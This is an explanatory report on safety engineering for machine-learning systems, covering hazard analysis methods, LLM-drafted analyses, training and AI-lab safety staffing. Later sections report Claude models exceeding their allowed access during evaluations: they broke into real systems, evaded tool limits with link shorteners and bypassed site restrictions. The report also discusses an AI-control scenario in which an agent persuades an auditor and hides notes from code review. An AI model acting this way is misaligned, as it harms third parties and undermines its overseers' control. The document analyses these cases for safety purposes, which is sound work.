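### Can a model's explanations serve as evidence?

Explanation methods try to show why a model gave a particular answer. Some highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. For the model that identified bears by the snow behind them, these methods should highlight the snow, and a safety engineer could see the problem without understanding neural networks.

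Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, asked 15 experts from German-speaking countries whether explainable AI (XAI) methods could help with certification. All knew about both subjects, although some had much more experience in one. Several had found errors during development by using explanations. They also thought explanations could improve communication between AI specialists and experts in the field where a company uses the model.

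They expected explanations to be much less useful as evidence for a certifier. Some thought the effect would be minor, and others saw explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside tests and mathematical proofs. Two methods can explain the same decision differently, some methods give a different explanation when run again, and a dishonest developer can produce almost any explanation.

Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, and assume that the evidence is correct. An explanation can be wrong even when the manufacturer is honest. A certifier would need to know a good deal about ML to judge it, so explanations are unlikely to remove the need for certifiers to learn ML. They seem more useful before certification, when an ML developer and a safety engineer can look together at a pedestrian the system failed to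 detect and work out what to test next.

### Do people read the documents?

These documents could become paperwork that one group writes for an auditor and the other never reads. SMIRK needed 34 items of evidence for one component on one empty road. Each retraining may require the team to update many of them, and the interviews about requirements debt suggest that teams can retrain a model faster than they can revise its documents.

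By contrast, most of the organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied wrote down too little about what they expected from a model or its data, and several interviewees said that more formal requirements had helped people understand each other. But few of those organisations appear to have been building safety-critical products, which involve much more paperwork. Busquim, Lima and Kalinowski, in *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, studied three further groups of practitioners and recommend concise documentation, which is probably the right compromise for the parts that both professions must read.

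A complete document can still contain serious mistakes. Imrie and colleagues' formula for rewarding the delivery vehicle subtracts a penalty for hitting the obstacle, but the penalty is already a negative number, so the printed formula gives the vehicle ten points for a collision. Their instructions for a mathematical check of the vehicle's behaviour also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the printed version requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. These are almost certainly slips in the write-up, since the trained vehicle avoided the obstacle in most missions. An ML developer or a safety engineer could have spotted either mistake by working through the formulas, but checking only that the paper had sections on rewards and verification would not have revealed them.

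There is little evidence that AMLAS makes products safer. Teams have applied it to cars, a wildfire alert system and medical software, which shows that they can use it. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating its effectiveness through case studies, which will give qualitative results. The most encouraging evidence comes from projects where a step in the method revealed a problem, such as the delivery vehicle's trouble near the obstacle and the new hazard in the prostate cancer software. But nobody ran the same projects without AMLAS, and a careful team might have found these problems without it.

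## Can hazard analysis and training give each group the other's skills?

AMLAS and similar methods are written for teams that include someone who can identify hazards and someone who can judge a model's test results. A company that lacks either skill can hire a specialist or train its staff. Researchers have tried hazard analysis with people who work on ML, and several institutes sell ML courses to safety engineers. Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models to draft parts of a hazard analysis.

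### One app, two kinds of hazard analysis

A hypothetical app recommends hiking trails. When a user asks for a short walk that suits a toddler, a large language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) turns the request into a database query and writes a reply from the results. The app is based on one in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* by Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), but the two short analyses below are invented.

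An FMEA starts with the product's functions. For each one, the team lists how it could fail, what would happen as a result, what could cause the failure and how anyone would notice. The team then scores how severe the effect is, how often the cause occurs and how hard the failure is to detect, each from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number.

| Function | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
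|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the request into a query | Leaves out "suits a toddler" | A family sets out on a trail that is too hard | 6 | 4 | 5 | 120 |
| Fetch the trail data | The database does not respond | The user gets no recommendation | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Write the reply | Mentions a water tap that does not exist | A hiker runs out of water | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

The team would deal with the imaginary tap first, perhaps by letting replies mention only facilities listed in the database. If that cut the occurrence score to 1, the risk priority number would fall to 64.

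Multiplying the scores can also rank a minor failure above a deadly one. A failure that could kill someone, with scores of 10, 2 and 3, gets 60, while a nuisance with scores of 3, 5 and 5 gets 75. A team that works strictly down the list would fix the nuisance first.

STPA starts with what people could lose. Here the loss is an injury to a hiker, and the hazard is a hiker on a trail in conditions that are dangerous for that person. The team then draws the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The app influences hikers through its recommendations, and hikers send back ratings. Park rangers close trails, and the company's staff update the database.

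Next, the team asks how each control action could be unsafe. For "recommend a trail", the team might get these answers from the standard checklist.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The app suggests nothing for a stormy day, so the hiker tries a path from memory |
| It happens in the wrong situation | The app recommends a ridge walk during a thunderstorm |
| It comes too early or too late | The app recommends a trail on Monday that floods before Saturday |
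| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A saved route stays on the phone after rangers close the trail |

Finally, the team looks for scenarios that would explain each answer. The app might recommend the ridge because the database contains distances and ratings but no weather. The rangers may have announced a closure on the park's website, but nobody copies those announcements into the database. Ratings may come mostly from people who walked in sunshine, because those who stayed at home in bad weather didn't leave any.

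No part of the app has failed in any of these scenarios. The FMEA has no row for the storm because no part of the app is meant to check the weather. An experienced team might still think of the storm, but the method does not prompt them to. STPA gives no scores, so the team still has to decide whether the storm matters more than the saved route.

Neither analysis measures how often the language model invents a water tap, so an ML developer has to test that. Both also depend on what the participants know. For example, a team that leaves the rangers out of its diagram will probably never ask about closures.

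### What ML practitioners made of the methods

In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). They explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten. The interviewees managed social and ethical risks, such as a chatbot that treats people from poor areas worse. Only two were engineers. The rest were researchers, advisers and managers, so the results apply more to people who review ML products than to people who build them.

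The interviewees strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA both offered a structure their own work lacked. Many liked FMEA's fixed order of steps, and others liked that STPA begins with the people affected. The interviewees could easily name ways a product could fail but doubted that they could find them all.

FMEA and STPA were harder to apply to the models themselves. FMEA needs a list of functions, but one research scientist said that a large model's functions have no clear boundaries. STPA requires a model of the entire system, and another scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write one down. Several people asked how either method could work for a product without a defined use, such as a general text or image generator.

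Other obstacles had little to do with knowledge. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a risk assessment can delay a launch. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies might need to hire a new type of person and change their incentives. An AI ethics analyst said that the team assessing a component may have no power to act on its findings, and a course in STPA would not give the team that power.

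Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) heard similar complaints in eight half-hour interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*. They approached 37 people and suspect that some were reluctant to discuss known risks because of legal liability. One interviewee had developed a new hazard analysis method and tried to introduce it at a company. The company liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule.

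In one anecdote, a team usually left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". In another, a systems engineer complained that other engineers withheld details from safety staff they considered not "technical enough". A real or perceived gap in expertise kept the safety staff from learning what they needed to know. ML training might help them, if only by making their colleagues take them more seriously.

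One company paid a bonus to employees who had reported a possible failure that later happened. The bonus rewarded good predictions, but employees received nothing if somebody prevented the failure they had reported.

### A longer trial on an image generator

Ten minutes of discussion cannot show what a method would find. In a later case study, *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods themselves to three stages of a text-to-image product's life. They first interviewed eight people who had built, evaluated or managed such products, and held workshops with 15 artists who used them.

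| Stage | Failures listed with FMEA | Example | Unsafe actions listed with STPA | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | A filter for foreign words also removes new English words | 22 | One team sends its filtering requirements to another too late |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | The filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters | 16 | New filters are not ready when the product launches |
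| An artist's use of the product | 11 | The artist cannot write prompts in their own language | 9 | A client tells the filmmaker too late what the video needs |

Both methods revealed the problem with new English words, which matters because such words often come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed the late requirements, because its diagram included the two teams as well as the filters. Testing the model alone would not reveal this kind of problem, which also left the risk managers for Oravizio without knowledge of the data.

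The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours analyzing each stage, or 60 to 72 hours for all six analyses, not counting the interviews and workshops. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the people who run a process should do its FMEA, and that STPA suits people who can see the whole system.

Four of the six authors had used the methods in training or at work, though none had ten years' experience. They checked their findings against published work and considered some new, but new findings aren't necessarily important. Nobody gave the same task to experienced safety engineers, or to ML developers working alone. The case study is good evidence that the methods can be applied to such a product, but it doesn't show that an ML developer could learn to apply them well.

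### A hazard analysis for two dollars

A language model could help most easily by reducing the time an analysis takes. Hong and colleagues applied STPA to the trail app using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which generated lists at each step for people to select from, merge and revise. They identified 20 groups of people or organisations with a stake in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost under $2.

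Reading the list at one minute per hazard would take more than 19 hours, so the team had the model merge similar entries under human supervision, which left 50. One was that the app might recommend trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". This entry combines harm to plants with harm to hikers, although the two need different safeguards.

The team then chose three hazards, which did not include the trail in dangerous conditions, and designed safeguards for them. The three were poor personalisation, no central dashboard for monitoring the app, and no way for users to withdraw consent to the use of their data.

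A safety engineer with a real product would almost certainly have started with the hazard that could kill someone. The language model had listed that hazard, but picking it out still took judgement. Hong and colleagues wanted to illustrate a method and may have had good reasons for starting with a different one.

The researchers expect language models to make hazard analysis accessible to developers without safety training, and they hope experts could then spread their time across more projects. But they warn that these developers may do the analysis superficially.

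### How good are the drafts?

Hong and colleagues did not compare their lists with an expert's. In a 2024 test by Charalampidou and colleagues, summarised in Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026), about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 produced needed an expert's correction. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report "a high degree of accuracy" for their own tool, which they tried on analyses built by engineers and researchers.

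In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), repeated queries brought the share of relevant items that models found in a document to about 92%, but each extra query also added wrong ones. If a system has 25 sensors, controllers and other parts that matter for control, at 92% the draft would leave out two of them, along with every unsafe action that involves them.

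Software can make the later steps more thorough. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for each of the four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. A language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. But the model also draws up the list of controllers, and nothing ensures that the list is complete. If the model omits the park rangers, the tool will create no slots for their control actions.

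Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to tools of this kind and derived eight rules for running them safely. They asked, for example, what happens if nobody records which model wrote an analysis. When they had the tool analyse its own design, a strong pair of models produced all eight rules, while a weaker pair produced only three. A company that switches to a cheaper model could therefore get a worse hazard analysis in the same format.

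The largest test covers the car industry's procedure for setting safety integrity levels, a different method from STPA. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 real-project cases in which a car produces unintended drive force. They gave 1,000 of these to nine language models, including GPT-5.5. The models had to describe what could happen and then rate its severity, exposure and controllability.

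The models were very good at identifying who was at risk. They did much worse at describing the chain of events, where the best score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the low scores may be unfair. In one example, the researchers fault a model for leaving out details such as a downhill road, but their printed description of the scenario doesn't mention a hill either.

The ratings were poor too. The researchers scored the resulting integrity levels with macro-F1, which weights rare and common levels equally and equals 1 for perfect answers. The best model scored 0.26. A few simple rules, such as giving every case with a pedestrian the highest severity, scored 0.17 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

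Many of the errors came from rating controllability. In one case, a car was slowing down at 40 km/h with a pedestrian crossing 33 metres ahead, about three seconds away at that speed. The experts considered this easy to control, but a model gave it the worst rating, which raised the integrity level from B to D.

That mistake would waste money, but rating a safety-relevant case as needing no integrity level could lead to deaths. The models did this in 15% of safety-relevant cases, and in 41% when the researchers asked them to write out their reasoning first.

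The test covers only one kind of malfunction, and stronger models have appeared since. But the tested models were weakest at rating controllability, which is where beginners most need accurate answers. Beginners can often recognise a plausible hazard, but they have little basis for questioning a controllability rating.

In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found similar recurring problems: missed rare hazards, duplicate entries and weak countermeasures. They also warn that many tests use public examples, which the models may have seen in training. That would inflate the scores, much as data leakage does.

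### Do such tools spread expertise or hide its absence?

Siddique argues that a hazard list drafted by software can make a good engineer worse at hazard analysis. An engineer who starts from a list tends to think in its categories and to spend most of the time checking the listed hazards instead of looking for missing ones. Engineers may also doubt a hazard they found themselves if the software did not list it. Managers who have seen the software produce a draft in minutes may allow less time for the analysis.

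Siddique turns this into a formula. Let *A* be the share of hazards that the language model finds, *H* the share that the engineer would find alone, *t* the share of the usual time that remains, and *r* the share of the engineer's ability that survives reading the draft. Then

share found = *A* + (1 − *A*) × *r* × *t* × *H*.

With *A* = 0.65, *H* = 0.85, *r* = 0.168 and *t* = 0.6, the result is 68%, worse than the engineer's 85% alone. Siddique calculates that the result is 90% if the engineer works first and the model only suggests additions.

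These inputs are assumptions that nobody has measured in safety work. The comparison is also uneven, because the 68% figure includes a 40% cut in time and the 90% figure includes none, although Siddique says time pressure affects both arrangements. The table applies the same conditions to both.

| Who starts | Full time | 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts and the engineer reviews | 70% | 68% |
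| The engineer works first and the model adds | 90% | 67% |

On these assumptions, letting the engineer start is much better, but the advantage disappears if managers don't leave enough time. A company that buys such a tool to shorten its schedule could lose the benefit of having an expert.

By the same formula, a beginner who would find only 30% of the hazards alone would end up with about 67% after reviewing the model's draft, whereas the expert would end up with fewer than when working alone. This assumes that the beginner keeps every real hazard in the draft. The choice of safeguards for the trail app gives some reason to doubt that.

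The tools probably give a team without a safety engineer a much better list than it would write itself, but also make the engineer's absence harder to notice, because the team's document would look like one from a team that has a safety engineer. An assessor could ask for the list the team wrote before opening the tool. If there isn't one, the analysis depends largely on the language model.

### What safety engineers learn about ML

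Courses that teach safety engineers about machine learning (ML) are short. SAE International's *Machine Learning for Safety Experts* takes 13 hours, about as long as one of the analyses of the image generator. It is for automotive safety engineers who have worked with standards such as ISO 26262 and already understand the basics of ML. They learn to derive safety requirements for an ML function from the whole system, look for weaknesses in the function and choose methods to deal with them. According to an earlier description from SAE International, the course has two instructors from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, and participants must pass an assessment to receive credit.

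Fraunhofer IESE, a sister institute, teaches safety engineers and data scientists together in a four-day seminar on AI assurance. The seminar ends with an exam and has a list price of €4,350 per person. Participants need basic statistics but no knowledge of safety engineering. The first day covers the fundamentals of both fields, the next two cover safety measures in specification, design, testing and data, and on the last day the class works on safety cases. The institute now runs the seminar only inside companies, which could help if a safety engineer and an ML developer from the same project attend together.

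Neither institute's course description reports a pass rate or any measurement of the skills participants gained. A provider could measure this fairly easily by giving participants a test report with hidden faults before the course and a similar one afterwards. The faults could include video frames from the same clip in both the training and test sets, or errors concentrated on a single kind of pedestrian.

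In thirteen hours, a safety engineer can probably learn to ask about both faults, to check what an ML developer means by "validation" and to stop treating successive video frames as independent. The engineer is unlikely to learn enough to work out, as McDermid and Jia did, why a sepsis program recommends sudden jumps in dose.

Universities can train people in more depth. The University of York, for example, has a doctoral training centre in the field. Jonathan How, a member of the National Academies committee, called in 2025 for a focused effort to educate the next generation of researchers and engineers, which would presumably require new graduate courses. He also suggested that companies train their current engineers. George Pappas, the committee's chair, wanted a new engineering discipline that combines the two fields. These are long-term plans, so a company with a product due next year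 will have to work with the people it can find now.

Professional bodies have mostly offered guidance. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, advises practitioners in both fields under ten "pillars of assurance", including hazard analysis, data, security, human factors, maintenance and law. The list can help a team notice what it has forgotten, but hardly anyone could be an expert in all ten areas.

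### All-rounders or teams?

In the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman argues that a team building robotaxis or other robots needs to understand four fields, and that many robotaxi problems came from teams that were weak in one of them.

| Field | What the team needs to understand | What a team without it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | How to identify hazards and reduce their risks | Software without bugs can still do something dangerous |
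| Security | How an attacker could exploit the system | A safeguard that someone can switch off remotely |
| Machine learning | Why a trained model's behaviour is statistical | A model that passes a test can still fail on a similar case |
| Human factors | How fast people react and how much they can take in | A backup driver who cannot respond in time |

Koopman describes a Waymo car that had stopped at a red light but could not confirm the light's colour, so it contacted a remote assistant, who said it was green. The car drove on, and a rider on a light motorcycle fell while trying to avoid it. An ML developer might conclude that the car needs a better traffic-light detector. A safety engineer might ask why one person's mistake was enough to send the car through a red light. A human factors specialist would want to know what the assistant could see and how quickly the company expected an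 answer.

The list leaves out knowledge of the place where people will use the product, which the nurses had at Duke and the rangers have in the trail example. Siddique's own account of what safety work requires includes this knowledge, along with technical knowledge of the system, familiarity with standards, experience of real failures and judgement about risk.

The best argument for training people in both fields is that some hazards can be spotted only by combining facts from each. For example, Uber's tracking software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. Someone trained in both ML and safety engineering could have noticed this hazard alone, whereas two specialists would have had to mention the right facts in the same conversation.

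But such people are scarce. Siddique notes that some engineers acquire this breadth over a career, but that companies cannot build their procedures around finding them. Someone who writes the requirements, trains the model and judges the tests also has nobody else to catch their mistakes. And few people with both ML and safety engineering skills will also understand security, human factors and how hikers behave.

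No study has compared the two arrangements on the same product. For most companies, a team of specialists who know enough to question each other seems the better choice, and a short course can probably teach them that much. It would also help to have an all-rounder, if the company can find one, to turn hazards into requirements for the model. An STPA session gives the specialists a reason to meet, since none of them can draw the whole control structure alone. For the trail app, the company should invite a ranger to the session.

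## What does the evidence imply for safety staffing at AI labs?

The company behind the hiking app can invite a park ranger to its hazard analysis. The AI lab that trained the app's language model can't do the same for every customer, because it doesn't know where people will use the model. Labs have safety teams, but most of those teams' work differs from what a safety engineer does on a car or an aircraft.

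### Two meanings of "safety"

In its study of safety-critical systems, the National Academies committee limited "safety" to physical harm to people, property and the environment. A separate note describes "AI safety" as broader and less well defined, and includes privacy, security, fairness and economic inequality in it. The committee left those concerns out of its study, though it said they may deserve urgent attention. It also did not focus on chatbots, so its finding of a divide between machine-learning developers and safety engineers doesn't necessarily apply to AI labs.

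A system card, which a lab publishes with a new model, describes how the lab tested that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers how the models respond to requests that break the company's rules and how they behave when operating a computer. It also covers reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

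Developers who build products on other companies' models often use "safety" in yet another sense. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, analysed interviews with 16 of them, which included an open question about AI safety. The developers talked about offensive or illegal answers, invented facts, leaked data and users who trick a model into breaking its rules. By contrast, IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or of damage to health, property or the environment.

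The interviewers redirected participants who brought up indirect harms such as superintelligence, so the study can't show how much developers worry about those harms. Only two of the 16 participants worked on safety-critical software.

| Who is speaking | What "safety" usually covers | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Injury, and damage to property or the environment | The whole system in its surroundings |
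| AI lab | Misuse, alignment and dangerous abilities | Mostly the model |
| Developer using another company's model | Offensive answers, invented facts, privacy leaks | Mostly the product's output |

The difference matters for hiring. The hiking app's language model could pass every test in a system card, and the app could still recommend a ridge walk in a thunderstorm. But a safety engineer from a carmaker may never have worked with a component that might try to deceive its inspectors.

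### Who does safety work at the labs?

There appears to be no public count of the people at any major lab who came from aviation, nuclear or automotive safety. There also seems to be no comparable total for all safety staff, and such a total would be hard to interpret while "safety" covers so many jobs.

The claim that labs lack safety engineers rests mainly on the labs' own documents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which explain how each company decides whether to develop and release a model. The companies mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. These frameworks date from 2024 and 2025, and a company may use a method that it doesn't describe.

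Most of the detail here comes from Anthropic because it has published long accounts of its own failures. This doesn't mean that other labs had fewer failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions staff who train models for alignment, staff who check the quality of training tasks, and a security team. It also reports that, in an effort that began in April 2026, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These moves were temporary, so the figure doesn't show how many safety specialists Anthropic employs.

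Most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. The large workforce had dealt with the hazards on its list, but the list was incomplete. Anthropic later acknowledged that the effort had overlooked its evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do), especially those that outside partners run.

By spring 2026 the company was also producing reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than staff could review the ones its software flagged. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs.

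Even so, reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training too long. More reviewers would help with the backlog but would do less about the wrongly dismissed warnings, which Anthropic is addressing by tightening its criteria.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: overseeing the company's risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

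Management must give safety teams enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved. It must also promote a culture in which employees can challenge decisions, have no incentive to take excessive risks and don't suffer retaliation for reporting concerns.

The code requires a company to decide who is responsible, which Arizona did not require of Uber. But it sets no minimum number of staff and doesn't require anyone trained in safety engineering. A lab could therefore fill all four roles with ML researchers, and the person who provides assurance might not know what to look for.

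Signatories must also send a first report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that looks less carefully for incidents will have fewer to report.

### What went wrong in 2026?

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several groups of cases in which its Claude models acted on real computer systems in ways nobody had intended. The most serious came from cybersecurity evaluations, which measure a model's hacking ability by having it try to break into mock systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in evaluations built by one outside partner. The models believed, or had at least been told in their instructions, that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the open internet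 and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Both organisations work on AI, so this is not an example of the gap between ML developers and safety engineers. But safety engineers routinely ask what each organisation in such a partnership assumes about the other.

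Anthropic found that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The prompt could have been a second layer, but it depended on the first. Its statement that Claude had no internet access became false when the environment was misconfigured, and may then have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

Anthropic now asks partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording remains a valid instruction even if the environment accidentally allows internet access. With the old wording, the mistake that allowed access would also make the statement false, disabling two safeguards at once. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure.

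The company also says that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents disclosed in July, because they happened in a partner's environment. This is accurate if the system ends at Anthropic's own network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, warn that drawing a system's boundary too narrowly is a cause of failure. Anthropic had supplied models without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the partner's settings were one of the few protections the public had against those models. Anthropic's new rules require partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, which better fits a boundary that includes partners.

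#### Finding the incidents

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August, while staff were preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

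Finding all four incidents is weaker reassurance than it sounds. If the catches are independent, a search that catches half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). The four were also alike, since they came from the same partner's evaluations. A different kind of incident could be harder to find, especially one that Claude doesn't recognise as a problem when it reviews its own transcripts.

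#### An outside assessor's evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. Outside assessors therefore also need someone to look for hazards in their own tests.

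#### The actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious cases, some involving websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-page fetching tool.

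An alignment researcher would ask why Claude did not stop at a restriction, while a safety engineer would ask why a model under test could submit a form to a real agency at all. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the hazard from those tests however the model behaves. But some of the cases came from ordinary internal use, where staff may need an agent (a model that can take actions such as running code) to use the web.

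Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but other labs can learn less from a short public description than an airline can from a full accident report. A confidential exchange between labs, or an investigator with access to all the records, could reduce this problem.

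The table's middle column sorts the main failures by kind. The last column is an inference about whose training best fits each failure.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Who was well placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A supposedly sealed test environment had internet access | Control across two organisations | A safety engineer who examined both |
| Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluations, after they had ended | Missing feedback | A safety engineer or security specialist |
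| Models kept going despite signs that the systems were real | Model behaviour | An alignment researcher |
| Claude evaded the limits of its fetch tool | Control and model behaviour | A security specialist and an alignment researcher |
| The January incident went unnoticed until August | Incident detection | An incident investigator |

Much of this table concerns control and detection, which a lab could have improved without any advance in alignment. Good security staff could have made those improvements, so the incidents don't prove that only a safety engineer would have helped.

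### Would a hazard analysis have found them?

Mylius tested STPA on a system that resembles these cases. An AI company lets an agent help with research on its own secret code, although nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. A weaker but trusted model checks its work, and a human auditor inspects anything suspicious. The scenario comes from an earlier sketch of a safety case for "AI control", which means safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to cause harm. (STPA uses "control" more broadly, for any command or constraint.)

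The analysis covers 13 parts of the company, including its developers, the auditor, the monitoring software and the file store. Mylius focuses on one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and traces four unsafe actions to possible causes.

| Unsafe action | How it could come about |
|---|---|
| Developers shut the agent down too late | Managers want the research finished, and security staff lack the authority to insist |
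| A reset fails to clear the agent's memory | The reset has a bug, and nothing checks that the memory is gone |
| The auditor approves malicious code | The agent has built up a relationship with one auditor and persuades that person |
| The agent keeps notes between tasks | It hides them in small changes to files, which code review doesn't notice |

Testing the model alone would not reveal the managers' impatience or the friendly auditor. The first row also resembles Uber's failure to act on known dangers. Mylius found causes that the earlier sketch had not made explicit, but that sketch was not meant to be complete. Another systematic method might also have found them. Nobody compared the results with a list from a lab's own staff, and Mylius worked from a published scenario rather than a real company's system.

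The analysis would not have caught the 2026 incidents because it excludes everything before deployment, including evaluations. It does list a similar hazard, an agent that opens unauthorised channels to the outside. But a team that applied the method only to deployed agents would have missed the partner's test environment, as Anthropic's 150 engineers did.

Mylius proposes a modest trial in which a lab chooses one threat and assigns one or two people to analyse it. Someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. The analysts would interview the staff who know the system, list unsafe actions and their causes, and compare the list with the hazards the lab already knows. The lab would record the trial's cost and the number and severity of new findings before deciding whether to continue.

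The precedent is a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on a service's reliability. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Because this judgement was made in hindsight and concerns conventional software, it is better evidence for a trial at an AI lab than for wide adoption.

### What assurance specialists say about the labs' safety cases

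In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks. The three University of York researchers think that AI researchers have borrowed the name and much of the reputation of safety cases without the process behind them. They argue that the success of safety cases in aviation is no reason to trust the borrowed version if it leaves out the techniques that worked there.

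Their main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model, whereas engineers in aviation or nuclear power start a safety case at the beginning of a design and maintain it until the product is scrapped. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices made throughout its design, and final tests are only part of the evidence. For a language model, the equivalent choices would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to use a new design whose reasoning is harder to follow.

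The 2026 incidents give this criticism some support. The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a perfect safety case for the released model would have come too late to prevent it.

Feakins and colleagues also found a published example that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. If the evidence were that a model failed 50 hacking tasks, someone would still have to explain why those tasks represent what a determined attacker could do with the model, which is probably the hardest part.

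AI researchers have reasons for departing from the older practice. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the broader literature on safety cases provides only a basic method, which may not transfer well to the most capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also mentions the criticism that a safety case can create false confidence, because a good one is very hard to write or review. Some researchers have begun to adopt stricter methods from safety engineering. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a demanding approach that Bloomfield and Rushby helped develop, to the argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks.

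Labs have also produced structured arguments. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues that the company's models do not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It does not cover deliberate misuse by people. The narrow scope makes the argument easier to check, but someone then has to make sure that the separate arguments together cover the whole company.

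Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the system's surroundings to the final safety case. They trace the failures of modern aircraft, including the 737 MAX crashes, to the fifth step, in which engineers check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. They found weak forms of assurance in the company and national AI frameworks they examined in 2024, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The usual remedy was to adjust the model, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. If aviation is any guide, labs put most of their effort into testing models and too little into working out what could go wrong around them.

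### How far do the methods transfer?

A safety engineer normally begins by describing where a system will operate, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, writing that the first five of their eight steps fall to whoever builds an application, and suggest that labs work through a set of representative applications instead. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, that testers often have no agreed right answer to check against, and that a product's owner may not control when the lab updates the model.

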